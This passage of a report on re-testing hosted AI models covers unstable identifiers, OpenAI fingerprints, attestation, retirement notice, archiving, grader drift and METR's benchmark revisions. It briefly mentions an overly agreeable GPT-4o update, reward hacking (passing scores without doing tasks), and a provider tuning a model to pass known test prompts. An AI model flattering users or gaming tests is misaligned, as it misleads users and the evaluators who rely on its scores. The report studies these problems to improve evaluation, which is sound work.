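A claim about *s* is "bound" for use in *C* if this condition holds and the identifier leads to a working model. Otherwise the claim is "unbound". An unbound claim may still be true of the configuration that someone tested, but a later user can't reliably reach that configuration through the identifier.

Suppose a laboratory reports that Model X refuses 98% of harmful requests. The laboratory tested one configuration and is implying that people who use Model X will get the same one, which may be untrue even if the test was sound. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. The name GPT-4o did not change. Two people who tested the model, one the week before the update and one while it was live, could have got conflicting results without either making a mistake.

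Version-control software computes a commit's identifier from the contents it refers to, so new contents get a new identifier. The name of a dated model snapshot is not computed from the model, so it refers to the same model only as long as the provider keeps its promise not to change it.

Ristea and Mavroudis's definition includes any component that may materially affect the behaviour under test, so the tester has to decide which differences count. A different type of GPU matters for a claim about an exact transcript, but probably not for one about refusal rates. Whether a hosted identifier is stable therefore depends on the claim being tested, and for claims about exact transcripts it might not stay stable for a day.

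Because outside testers can't stop a provider from changing the model behind an identifier, they can only make their claims narrower. Writing "Model X refuses 98% of harmful requests" can lead readers to apply the figure to whatever version is current when they read it. A tester could instead report that Model X refused 98% of a specific set of prompts sent from a US account between 3 and 5 August. That statement will still be true after the provider changes the model, and every detail in it comes from the record of calls.

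### OpenAI's system fingerprint

OpenAI's older Chat Completions API can return a field called system_fingerprint, a short code that OpenAI says identifies the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration options. The code seems to give developers a simple way to check whether a configuration is still the same, since a new code would suggest that something had changed on OpenAI's servers.

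Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code is steady enough for this. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI identifiers in batches of 100 requests, with about two batches a day for each identifier. They used a single US account, a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed, so any variation in the code had to come from OpenAI's side. They collected 11,600 observations for each identifier, or 69,600 in total.

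| Identifier | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Even the steadiest identifier, the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes. The last column also limits how often two calls can agree. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of calls that returned code *k*, the chance that two calls picked at random have the same code is

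$$\sum_k p_k^2 \le \max_k p_k$$

which is at most 18.8% for the May 2024 snapshot and 7.2% for gpt-4.1. A tester who compared two of these calls at random, and took a new code as a sign of a new model, would have raised the alarm at least four times in five.

A new code doesn't show that the weights have changed, because by OpenAI's definition it could also come from different infrastructure or a different configuration option. The code also changes when the tester changes a request parameter. A new code doesn't show that the model behaves differently either, since new serving software may give the same answers or differ only in rounding. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, warns that answers can vary even when both the seed and the fingerprint are the same.

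Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that their figures undermine the assumption that a dated name leads to a consistent serving configuration. This is fair if the configuration includes every machine and software version. But they counted codes without comparing the accompanying answers, so the survey is not evidence that OpenAI swapped the weights behind a dated name. Only repeating the behavioural test could show whether users would have noticed anything.

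Large collections of codes revealed overlaps between identifiers that single codes could not. The gpt-4o alias and the August 2024 snapshot shared 121 codes, 94% of those the snapshot returned. This fits OpenAI's statement in its documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot. Similarly, gpt-4.1 returned 156 of the 163 codes that its dated snapshot returned. It also returned 67 codes that never appeared under the snapshot, though some of these may have been rare. The May and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o shared no codes with each other or with any other identifier.

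The system_fingerprint field is unlikely to last. As of November 2026, OpenAI marks both it and the seed setting as deprecated, which usually means that a company discourages using a feature and may remove it. The example response in OpenAI's reference no longer includes a fingerprint, and Ristea and Mavroudis found no such field in the newer Responses API. Testers who still receive the fingerprint might as well save it, but they shouldn't build a long-running study around it.

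### Proof from the hardware

A provider could offer much stronger evidence through hardware attestation. It would run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. As the model loads, the hardware computes hashes of the weights and the serving software. It issues a signed report that ties those hashes to a signing key inside the protected area, and the software there uses the key to sign every answer. Without seeing the weights, a customer can check the signature on an answer, check the report behind the key, and compare the hashes with those from an earlier evaluation. If everything matches, the same configuration produced both sets of answers.

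None of the 13 providers in the 2026 documentation survey had made public a link between a published safety evaluation and the model in service. Attestation could provide that link, because an evaluator would print the hashes next to the scores and anyone could check later answers against them.

Any change to the attested configuration produces a different report, even a routine security update that doesn't affect the model's answers. A separate hash for each component would make the report more useful, because a reader could see that the same weights were running under newer software. The report also covers only what the provider puts inside the protected area, so two reports could match even if a search tool or filter on another server had changed.

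The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose keys authenticate the hardware, and trust the provider to set up the environment correctly. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure. A possible alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which can show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer without revealing anything else about the model. This would reduce the need to trust the hardware, but researchers are still working out how to do it for large models.

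An outsider can't make a provider's machines produce an attestation report just by requesting one, but a regulator could require it by law, or a large customer could ask for it in a contract. Ristea and Mavroudis expect attestation at commercial scale to need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key management system that does not yet exist for AI services. They think it best suits regulatory work, where providers have a reason to cooperate with auditors.

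An outsider can send the same prompts in every wave, without the provider's help, and compare the new answers with the saved ones. Statistical tests can estimate whether the answers differ by more than chance. Ristea and Mavroudis caution that this can't prove the model is unchanged, since a provider that knows the prompts could tune a new model to answer them like the old one. They suggest publishing some of the prompts, so that others can repeat the check, and keeping the rest private. If the answers change only on the private prompts, the provider may have adapted to the public ones.

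Ristea and Mavroudis also recommend replacing the private prompts over time, because a provider could find them in its logs. The tester should add each new prompt at least one wave before dropping the one it replaces, because a new prompt has no earlier answers to compare with until its second wave.

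## How long old models and their records stay available

Repeated tests of a hosted model end when the provider retires it, often little more than a year after its release. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists seven Claude models with 2025 dates in their identifiers. By 30 November 2026, the company had retired five of them and scheduled a sixth, Claude Opus 4.5, for retirement in January 2027. It retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, the same month it published the refusal score for Opus 4.8, so outsiders had little time to run both models on the same prompts.

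### A study that lost three of its four models

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) describes how model retirements disrupted his own research. In September 2025, he had four models play a venture capital investor. Each read the same startup pitch 5,400 times, with only the founders' names and universities changed, and decided whether to invest and how much. When he wanted to repeat the test a year later, Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral AI had retired Mistral Large 2.1, and Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the shared service he had used. He could therefore no longer repeat 16,200 of the 21,600 original calls in the same way. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under its old identifier, and OpenAI has since announced that it will shut that model down too.

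Because of the losses, GPT-4.1 was the only old model he could test on the same day as its successor. For the other three providers, he had to compare an old model's answers from 2025 with a new model's answers from 2026, so he can't separate the effect of the new model from other changes in between.

Some of the records were also missing. Facchini's software hadn't saved the model names that the providers returned in 2025, so he later looked for other evidence of which models had answered. For three models, he found billing records whose token totals matched his own to within a few per cent. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back to September 2025, so his only evidence for GPT-4.1 is the code that sent the requests. The prompts survived because he had saved the finished text of each one on the day, and he could show that the 2026 file matched it byte for byte.

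### How much notice providers give

Facchini also collected 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of six firms, as they stood on 29 October 2026. The firms' stated minimum notice for their standard models ranged from none to six months. The table lists those minimums alongside some recent retirements.

| Provider | Stated minimum | Recent case | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
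| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-5, shutdown 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1, shutdown 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5, retired 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash, shut down 1 June 2026 | 3½ months |
| Google | None | Gemini 3.7 Flash, redirected 8 October 2026 | None in the release notes |
| Mistral AI | 6 months | Mistral Large 2.1, retired 31 May 2026 | 3 months |
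| Together AI | 2–3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1, withdrawn 14 May 2026 | Facchini found only the removal date |

Facchini could compare promised and actual notice in two cases, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2.1, and both providers gave half the notice they had promised. The providers' own pages support his finding. Mistral AI's page *Mistral Large 2.1* dates the model's deprecation to 27 February 2026, about three months before its retirement. OpenAI gave GPT-4o the same three months as GPT-4.1. Its policy allows faster retirements for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason for this one.

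Two cases are too few to show that providers usually break their promises. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1. Anthropic met its 60-day minimum for every retirement it lists, though its five announcements in 2026 each gave only 60 to 62 days. Other cases are worse than the ones Facchini checked. On 29 September 2026, Mistral AI announced that it would retire a document-reading model, OCR 4.0, and an experimental model, Leanstral 1.5, the next day, although the shortest notice period in its *Model lifecycle policy* is one month.

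A customer has little recourse when this happens. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or a notice period for a particular model, and every contract let the provider change or discontinue the service. Anthropic's 60 days' notice appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. Facchini was the only person who coded the passages, with help from a language model. He looked only at public documents, so a large customer may have negotiated better terms.

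Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and announced eight weeks later that requests for gemini-3.7-flash were going to gemini-3.8-flash. This is harder for a tester to handle than an ordinary shutdown, because requests to a retired model normally return an error and stop the test, while here the test would have continued with a different model. Facchini concludes from the documents that the change does not show in the model's responses, but he reports no calls to the old name after the switch, so the returned model name is still worth checking.

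Together AI also redirects some requests. Its documentation lists a redirect from DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-R1-0528, a newer version which the company says has the same architecture with "targeted improvements". These improvements could easily change the behaviour a tester is measuring.

### Planning for the last wave

Suppose a provider gives *N* days' notice and a tester runs a wave every *D* days. In the worst case the announcement comes just after a wave, and the schedule then leaves room for

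$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{D} \right\rfloor$$

more waves, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 60 days' notice, a wave every 30 days leaves at least two. A wave every 90 days may leave none.

The tester can add an unscheduled wave after the announcement, but has to hear about it first. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are actively using the model, but someone who runs one wave a year may not count as active, so it is safer to check automatically. A program can request OpenAI's list of available models through the API, and the list has an optional field for each model's shutdown date. For other providers, the tester can check a weekly saved copy of the deprecation page, which also adds to the archive. The copies need to be frequent because a shutdown can be announced at short notice. On 30 September 2026, Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, an independent log of changes to Google's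 documentation, recorded that three video models had gone from having no announced shutdown date to a date 22 days away.

Some providers publish an earliest retirement date long before they announce the actual one. Anthropic's page gives 1 September 2027 for Claude Fable 5.1, a year after its release. These dates help in choosing which models to include in a series, but they don't guarantee access in the meantime. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026 under the US export control directive, according to Facchini, so a wave planned for those weeks would have failed. Google's *Gemini deprecations* also describes its listed dates as the earliest possible, but customers reported in a Google developer forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, that the model had begun returning errors before its listed date of 16 October 2026.

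The last wave should be larger than the others, since the tester can't collect more samples afterward. The tester should draw extra samples for each prompt and add questions that might matter later. The last wave is also the last chance to run the old model and its likely replacement in the same week, which Facchini could do for only one of his four pairs. If a provider doesn't promise notice before withdrawing a model, any wave could be the last, so the tester should never put off an important question.

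A model can also remain available with new limits on who can use it or which settings they can change. On 18 September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had used them before, but said the models were not deprecated. A laboratory that had already used them could continue its series of tests, but one that had not could not start using them to check the results. Anthropic removed the temperature setting and two related sampling settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Tests that depend on a low temperature have to stay on an earlier version, and even there the newest Claude models reject any value but the default. Fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own data, disappear from OpenAI's service along with the model they were built on.

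Researchers can lose access to a model in a chat product more than a year before they lose it in the API. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but plans to keep it in the API until 1 April 2027. OpenAI's list also resolves the developer forum question about gpt-5-mini. The undated alias and the dated snapshot are both scheduled to shut down on 11 December 2026, one day later than the date in the notice the customer quoted.

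Cloud companies that resell a model may keep it for longer. Anthropic lets Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of its service set their own retirement dates. In September 2026, a software directory's entry, *Claude Opus 4*, still listed that model on both, three months after Anthropic had retired it. A directory is weak evidence, but a tester can check with a single request. Switching to a reseller also changes the host, which raises the same doubts that Ding and colleagues had when they followed DeepSeek V3 from one host to another. Databricks also resells models. If a developer gives less notice of a retirement than Databricks promises its own customers, Databricks tries to cover the rest of the notice period by redirecting requests to a similar version. This could mislead a tester, who may be using a different model by the end of that period.

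Records kept on a provider's website can become unavailable, just as the model can. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its hosted Evals service, where customers built and ran tests, and for the prompts they had stored for reuse. According to the directory's entry on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic withdrew the model's documentation page when it retired the model. Testers should download usage histories, test definitions and documentation as soon as a wave of testing ends.

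### Preserved weights and usable models

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write a report on each model when retiring it, including an interview with the model about its development and use. Anthropic describes keeping the weights as a small, cheap first step that means it could make old models available again.

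Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights rules out the worst outcome, in which nobody could ever run an old model again. It gives outside researchers no right to run one, and Anthropic acknowledges on its deprecation page that they lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies". The company hopes to reopen past models eventually but has given no date. The promise would end with the company, and it mentions the weights but not the serving software and filters needed to reproduce the old configuration.

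Claude Opus 3 is the exception because people can still use it after its retirement on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can use it in the chat product, and anyone can apply for API access, which the company intends to grant liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 for its character and popularity with users and has not promised to keep other models available this way, so a researcher who needs Claude Opus 4 can't count on having the same access.

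Promises comparable to Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights are hard to find. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote in November 2025 that he had seen nothing like it at other AI companies. OpenAI's deprecation page contains no promise to keep weights, but in some cases a customer can pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, an option Anthropic's page doesn't offer. OpenAI must therefore keep at least some retired models in working order, but customers have to ask its sales team for access, and a university group may not be able to afford it.

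A preserved model is much easier to access if its weights are open. After Together AI's shared service switches to a newer version, customers can still run the original, such as the first DeepSeek-V3, on a dedicated endpoint (hardware reserved for them). The DeepSeek model that Facchini lost may therefore be recoverable for a fee. A researcher who has downloaded the weights can run the model without Together AI.

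### What the law makes developers keep

The main AI laws require companies to keep documents and, in some cases, test results, but none requires them to keep a retired model in working order for outside researchers.

The European Union's AI Act has the longest retention period. For high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation, including test reports, available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, must keep records of their tests and the results and give them to regulators on request. If the developer is outside the EU, its representative there must keep a copy for ten years. These records could help a regulator reconstruct what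 a company knew about a model in 2026, but they are less useful to outside testers, who have no general right to see them.

Facchini notes that a company selling a high-risk system has to monitor it for its whole lifetime, even if the system runs on another company's model. He reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to that model. The seller could therefore be legally required to watch for changes that the model's developer doesn't have to announce.

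California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release a new one, and larger developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A company may redact sensitive material from the published version, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law covers documents and summaries of assessments, and does not create an archive of raw test results or weights.

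In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have required developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. Developers would have had to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, so this requirement may not have survived. Even the earlier version didn't require developers to keep the model itself, which someone would need to repeat the tests.

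Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent bias audit of the automated tools they use in hiring, and they may rely on an audit for up to a year. The city's rules also require them to keep a summary of the results online until at least six months after they last use the tool. Facchini points out that a year is longer than any notice period he found. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks under its own name, so if a hiring tool built on it had been audited at the model's release, the audit could have remained acceptable for another ten months. He suggests that a deprecation notice or a redirection should trigger a new audit. This would help an employer who hears about the change in time, but an employer with no notice would still be using an unaudited model until the new audit was finished.

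### Should old models stay runnable?

Anthropic's main argument for retiring models is cost. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes the company's explanation that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. Each model needs graphics processors kept available and engineers to maintain its software, even if few people use it. Google gave a similar reason for limiting access to Gemini 2.5, saying the limit would preserve capacity for existing users.

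That is a good argument against offering every old model to everyone at all times, but a weaker one against opening a model for a few days a year, which would be enough for most research. One of Facchini's runs on Claude in October 2026, with 5,400 calls, took about 66 minutes. Commenters on Mowshowitz's post disagreed about how much occasional restarts would save. One expected them to cost nearly as much as running the model all the time. Another thought the computing would cost next to nothing but worried about getting old software to work again. The second commenter is probably closer to the truth, at least for a provider that saves the software with the weights and occasionally tests restoring the model.

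A model on an active server is easier to steal or misuse than one in storage. An old model may also lack newer safeguards, and anyone who has found a jailbreak for it can keep using that jailbreak as long as the model is reachable. These risks are a strong reason to keep retired models away from the public, but a weaker reason to refuse vetted researchers who use named accounts, accept a limit on requests and let the provider log their activity.

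Withdrawing unsafe models makes the conflict worse, because these are often the models researchers most need to study. For example, OpenAI was right to withdraw the overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025, but anyone who wants to know how that behaviour arose, or whether a test would have caught it, needs that version. OpenAI could keep it after removing it from the product. If a model is too dangerous even for vetted researchers to use, the provider or a government institute could run their prompts for them and return the answers after a safety review. Outsiders would have to trust whoever ran the prompts, but they would still get new evidence about the old model.

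Storing weights is cheap, so other providers have little reason not to match Anthropic's promise to do it. Keeping models runnable costs more, so it makes sense to start with those whose results other people still rely on, such as a model named in a published safety evaluation or one behind a hiring tool whose bias audit is still valid.

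## Keeping the test and its graders the same

Even a perfectly preserved model can score differently a year later if the test, its software or its graders have changed. This is called instrument drift. It is the most likely reason Claude Opus 4 scored more than a point worse on Anthropic's refusal test in August 2025 than in May, after Anthropic had revised the test. Testers can't avoid such changes entirely, because tests contain mistakes that need fixing and become too easy as models improve. But they can check for changes in every wave of testing and measure how much each one affects the scores.

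### Prompts, software and answer keys

The simplest change to a test is a reworded prompt. In January 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, revised its suite of software tasks, changing the definitions of 40. It mostly revised or removed tasks whose descriptions were confusing, whose scoring code had errors, or which a model could easily pass without doing the work. A clearer description can raise the score of a model that is no more capable than before. To catch a rewording, the tester can hash every finished prompt and compare the hashes with those from the last wave. This also catches accidental changes, such as a template that now inserts a different date. A hash doesn't show how much the new wording matters, so the tester should send both versions to one unchanged model in the same week.

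At the same time, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, a system it built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. In tests like these, a model works through a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds back the results, so a new system can change how well the model does. METR ran five models on its old tasks in both systems and compared their success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, while the other three showed no significant difference.

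This difference would not have been visible in METR's headline figures, which give each model's 50% time horizon. That is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. For o3 it was 94 minutes in Vivaria (confidence interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes in Inspect (39 to 150). Those intervals account for the possibility of METR picking different tasks. Both systems used the same tasks, so comparing the results task by task removes that uncertainty and makes a small, consistent difference visible.

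Testers can't always keep the software identical. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* mentions that METR slightly modified its scaffold for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. A tester who makes such a change should record it and, if possible, also run an older model in the modified scaffold.

Mistakes in the answer key are harder to spot. Suppose the key is wrong for ten questions in a test of 200. When someone corrects it, a strong model that had answered nine of the ten correctly gains 4.5 points, while a weaker one that had answered four correctly gains only 2. If the correction falls between two waves, these gains look like progress. A common sign of a wrong key is that several good models independently give the same "wrong" answer. The tester can then correct the key and re-mark all the stored answers, including those from earlier waves.

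Scoring programs can also be too generous. A model reward-hacks when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for reward hacks, and several people review the flagged runs before it changes any scores. Doing this for an old model requires full transcripts of its runs, because a stored "pass" doesn't show how the model passed.

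### AI judges

Many tests use a language model to grade the answers, as Anthropic's refusal test does. If the judge is a hosted model, its provider can change it like any other. Even a slightly different judge can distort the results when the behaviour is rare. Let *h* be the true share of harmful answers, *s* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The tester will report a rate of

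$$q = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them. If it also flags 0.5% of the harmless answers, the tester reports 2.29%. If a new version of the judge flags 1.5% of the harmless answers instead, the tester reports 3.27% for the same answers. The difference is about as large as the one between Anthropic's published scores for Opus 4 and Opus 4.8.

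To detect changes in the judge, the tester can keep a control set of stored answers that people have already graded and have the judge regrade it in every wave. The set needs many harmless answers, perhaps thousands, because a rise in the judge's error rate on them from 0.5% to 1.5% adds only five mistakes in 500 answers.

An open-weight judge is the safest choice because the tester can freeze it. If the tester must replace the judge, the new one should grade the old answers too. LMSYS, which ran the model-comparison site Chatbot Arena, similarly used a single language model to label the difficulty of every prompt in its log, so the labels mean the same thing for prompts from 2023 and 2024.

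### Human graders on Chatbot Arena

People's standards can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied this with votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The study used 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of fixed models (dated snapshots and open-weight models) and left out aliases.

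They estimated the trend with the equation

$$y_{ipt} = \alpha_p + b\,m_t + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

where *y* is 1 if vote *i* on pair *p* was "both are bad" and 0 otherwise, *m<sub>t</sub>* is the number of months since May 2023, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. Each pair has its own baseline, *α<sub>p</sub>*, so *b* depends only on how verdicts on the same two models changed over time.

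The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. A simpler count covered the fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters' preferences between the two models were much steadier. In 2024, the "both are bad" share rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner had a trend of 0.00 (standard error 0.13). The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months of the data, when there were few votes, so the finding of a stable ranking applies only from about December 2023.

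Across the whole site, including models that joined later, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The models improved a great deal over that period. By the site's ratings, a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. The share of "both are bad" votes did not reflect this improvement.

Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the drift. For each of 18 models with enough votes, they used pairs without that model to estimate how much harsher verdicts had become each month, then subtracted that amount from the verdicts on pairs that included the model. Before the adjustment, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, with an average trend of 1.40 points a month. The adjustment reduced the average to 0.19.

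### Did the voters change?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the voters became pickier. One objection is that a fixed version on Arena was not a frozen state, because whoever served a model could change the rest of its configuration. Vendors still served many of the models, including the OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots.

The researchers looked for signs of such changes in the length of each model's answers. Only 8 of the 40 models gave answers of a stable length. Claude 3 Opus's answers got 3.2% shorter each month, for example, and Llama 3 70B's got 5.9% longer. This is weak evidence of changes in serving, because visitors may have started asking for different things. A stable length doesn't rule out a change either, because a model compressed to fewer bits per weight might write just as much but make more mistakes.

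| Votes included | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All pairs of fixed models | 1.71 points |
| Both models open-weight | 2.12 |
| Both models OpenAI or Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
| Both models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Same voter ID and same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |

The rise is about a third smaller on pairs with stable answer lengths, so changes in serving may explain part of it, although those pairs also cover different models and months. Serving changes probably don't explain most of the rise. Verdicts on open-weight pairs became harsher even faster than verdicts on OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots, so changes at those two companies can't be the main cause. Separate changes by hosts could be the main cause only if they made nearly all the models worse over the same period while hardly affecting which of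 two models people preferred.

A change that affected every model at once, such as harder prompts, is more difficult to rule out. Controlling for language, code, maths and seven difficulty labels reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points, but the log doesn't include the text of the prompts, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical ones. Harder prompts would also have lowered verdicts on the reference pairs, so the adjustment would have removed their effect along with that of stricter voters. The drop from 1.40 to 0.19 is therefore good evidence against separate declines in individual models, but it can't distinguish stricter voters from harder prompts.

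The comparison within voter IDs has the same weakness, because one person may ask harder questions over time. The IDs also come from network addresses, so several people in an office or household might share one. Stricter voters are therefore the best explanation for most of the rise, but Chen and colleagues reached that conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations. They suggest a more direct test, in which people first see either stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers.

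Saved answers are also the best way to correct for changes in how human graders score. The tester can mix old answers in with the new ones, without labels, and use any change in the old answers' grades to adjust the new answers' grades. Chen and colleagues also recommend asking graders separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. They advise reporting unadjusted scores as well, because people's needs may have grown, and a product that no longer meets them is a problem even if it hasn't changed.

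### Questions that later models met in training

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of a public test. This is called contamination. It doesn't affect a frozen model whose training ended before the test came out, but it can make a later model look more capable than it is.

A common sign of contamination is that a model does unusually well on public questions compared with private ones. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. When METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons without the public tasks, most changed by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

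METR suspects that this was a false alarm. Almost all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run, while Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR can't verify that from outside, but it ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar tasks elsewhere. The suite has so few long tasks that doing well on a handful of them can change the result a lot.

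A tester can check for signs that a new model has seen the public questions by writing new ones of the same kind and difficulty, then giving both sets to the new model and a frozen old one. If the new model's lead is much smaller on the new questions, the model has probably seen the public ones. The tester then has to keep the new questions private. METR, for instance, runs its private tasks on open-source models only through hosts that don't retain the data.

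### Bridge runs

Even a test without mistakes may need replacing. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, the suite that METR had expanded in January was already nearly saturated, meaning that it had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. A bridge run connects the old and new tests. The tester runs an old model on the new test, or a new model on the old one. Suppose both are possible and give these scores:

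| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 62 | 68 |
| New model | 71 | 75 |

Someone who compares the old model's original score with the new model's latest one sees a rise of 13 points. If the tester changes the test first and then the model, the rise splits into 6 points for the test and 7 for the model:

$$75 - 62 = (68 - 62) + (75 - 68) = 6 + 7$$

If the tester changes the model first, it splits into 9 points for the model and 4 for the test:

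$$75 - 62 = (71 - 62) + (75 - 71) = 9 + 4$$

The new model scores 9 points higher than the old model on the old test and 7 points higher on the new test, and both differences are correct. They differ because the new test is 6 points easier than the old one for the old model, but only 4 points easier for the new model. Someone continuing the old series would use the 9-point difference, while someone starting a new series would use the 7-point difference. The tester can average the differences to get 8 points for the change of model and 5 for the change of test, but should still publish all four scores. Each score also has sampling noise, which could easily explain a two-point disagreement on a small test.

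If the only surviving records are the scores of 62 and 75, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the test and how much from the model. The new test might be 13 points easier, with the models equally good, or it might be 20 points easier, with the new model 7 points worse.

Of the two bridge runs, only the one that produces the 68 requires the old model in working order. The tester can get the 71 by running the new model on the old test with its original software, even after the provider has retired the old model. It is therefore worth archiving a test in full before replacing it.

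### METR's revised time horizons

METR made real bridge runs for its January 2026 revision, called Time Horizon 1.1. It ran three models on both sets of tasks in both software systems. These are o3's time horizons:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The total rise is 25 minutes. If the software is changed first, the new software subtracts 16 minutes and the new tasks add 41. If the tasks are changed first, the new tasks add 22 minutes and the new software adds 3, so even the direction of the software's effect depends on the order. The confidence intervals are wide, and some of this is probably noise. Across the models it compared, METR found that the new software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes.

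The new suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR made new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR measured two of the 14, an early version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks using the old software, just before their provider withdrew them.

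| Model | Old estimate | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Opus 4.5's horizon is 34 times as long as that of GPT-4 (1106) in the old estimates and 89 times as long in the new ones. If METR had measured only Opus 4.5 on the new suite and kept the old figure for GPT-4, the ratio would have been 38, and a reader might have thought that the new tasks had hardly changed the ratio.

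METR's estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 also changed, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two trends don't measure quite the same thing. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the new trend.

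On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated the horizons. It fits a curve to each model's results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and a larger *β* makes the curve steeper. METR's software had been penalising large values of *β*, which made the curves too shallow. Strong models pass most of the suite, so their curves fall to 50% only among the longest tasks, and a shallower curve reaches that point at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. For Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives a horizon of about 14.5 hours before the correction and 12 after.

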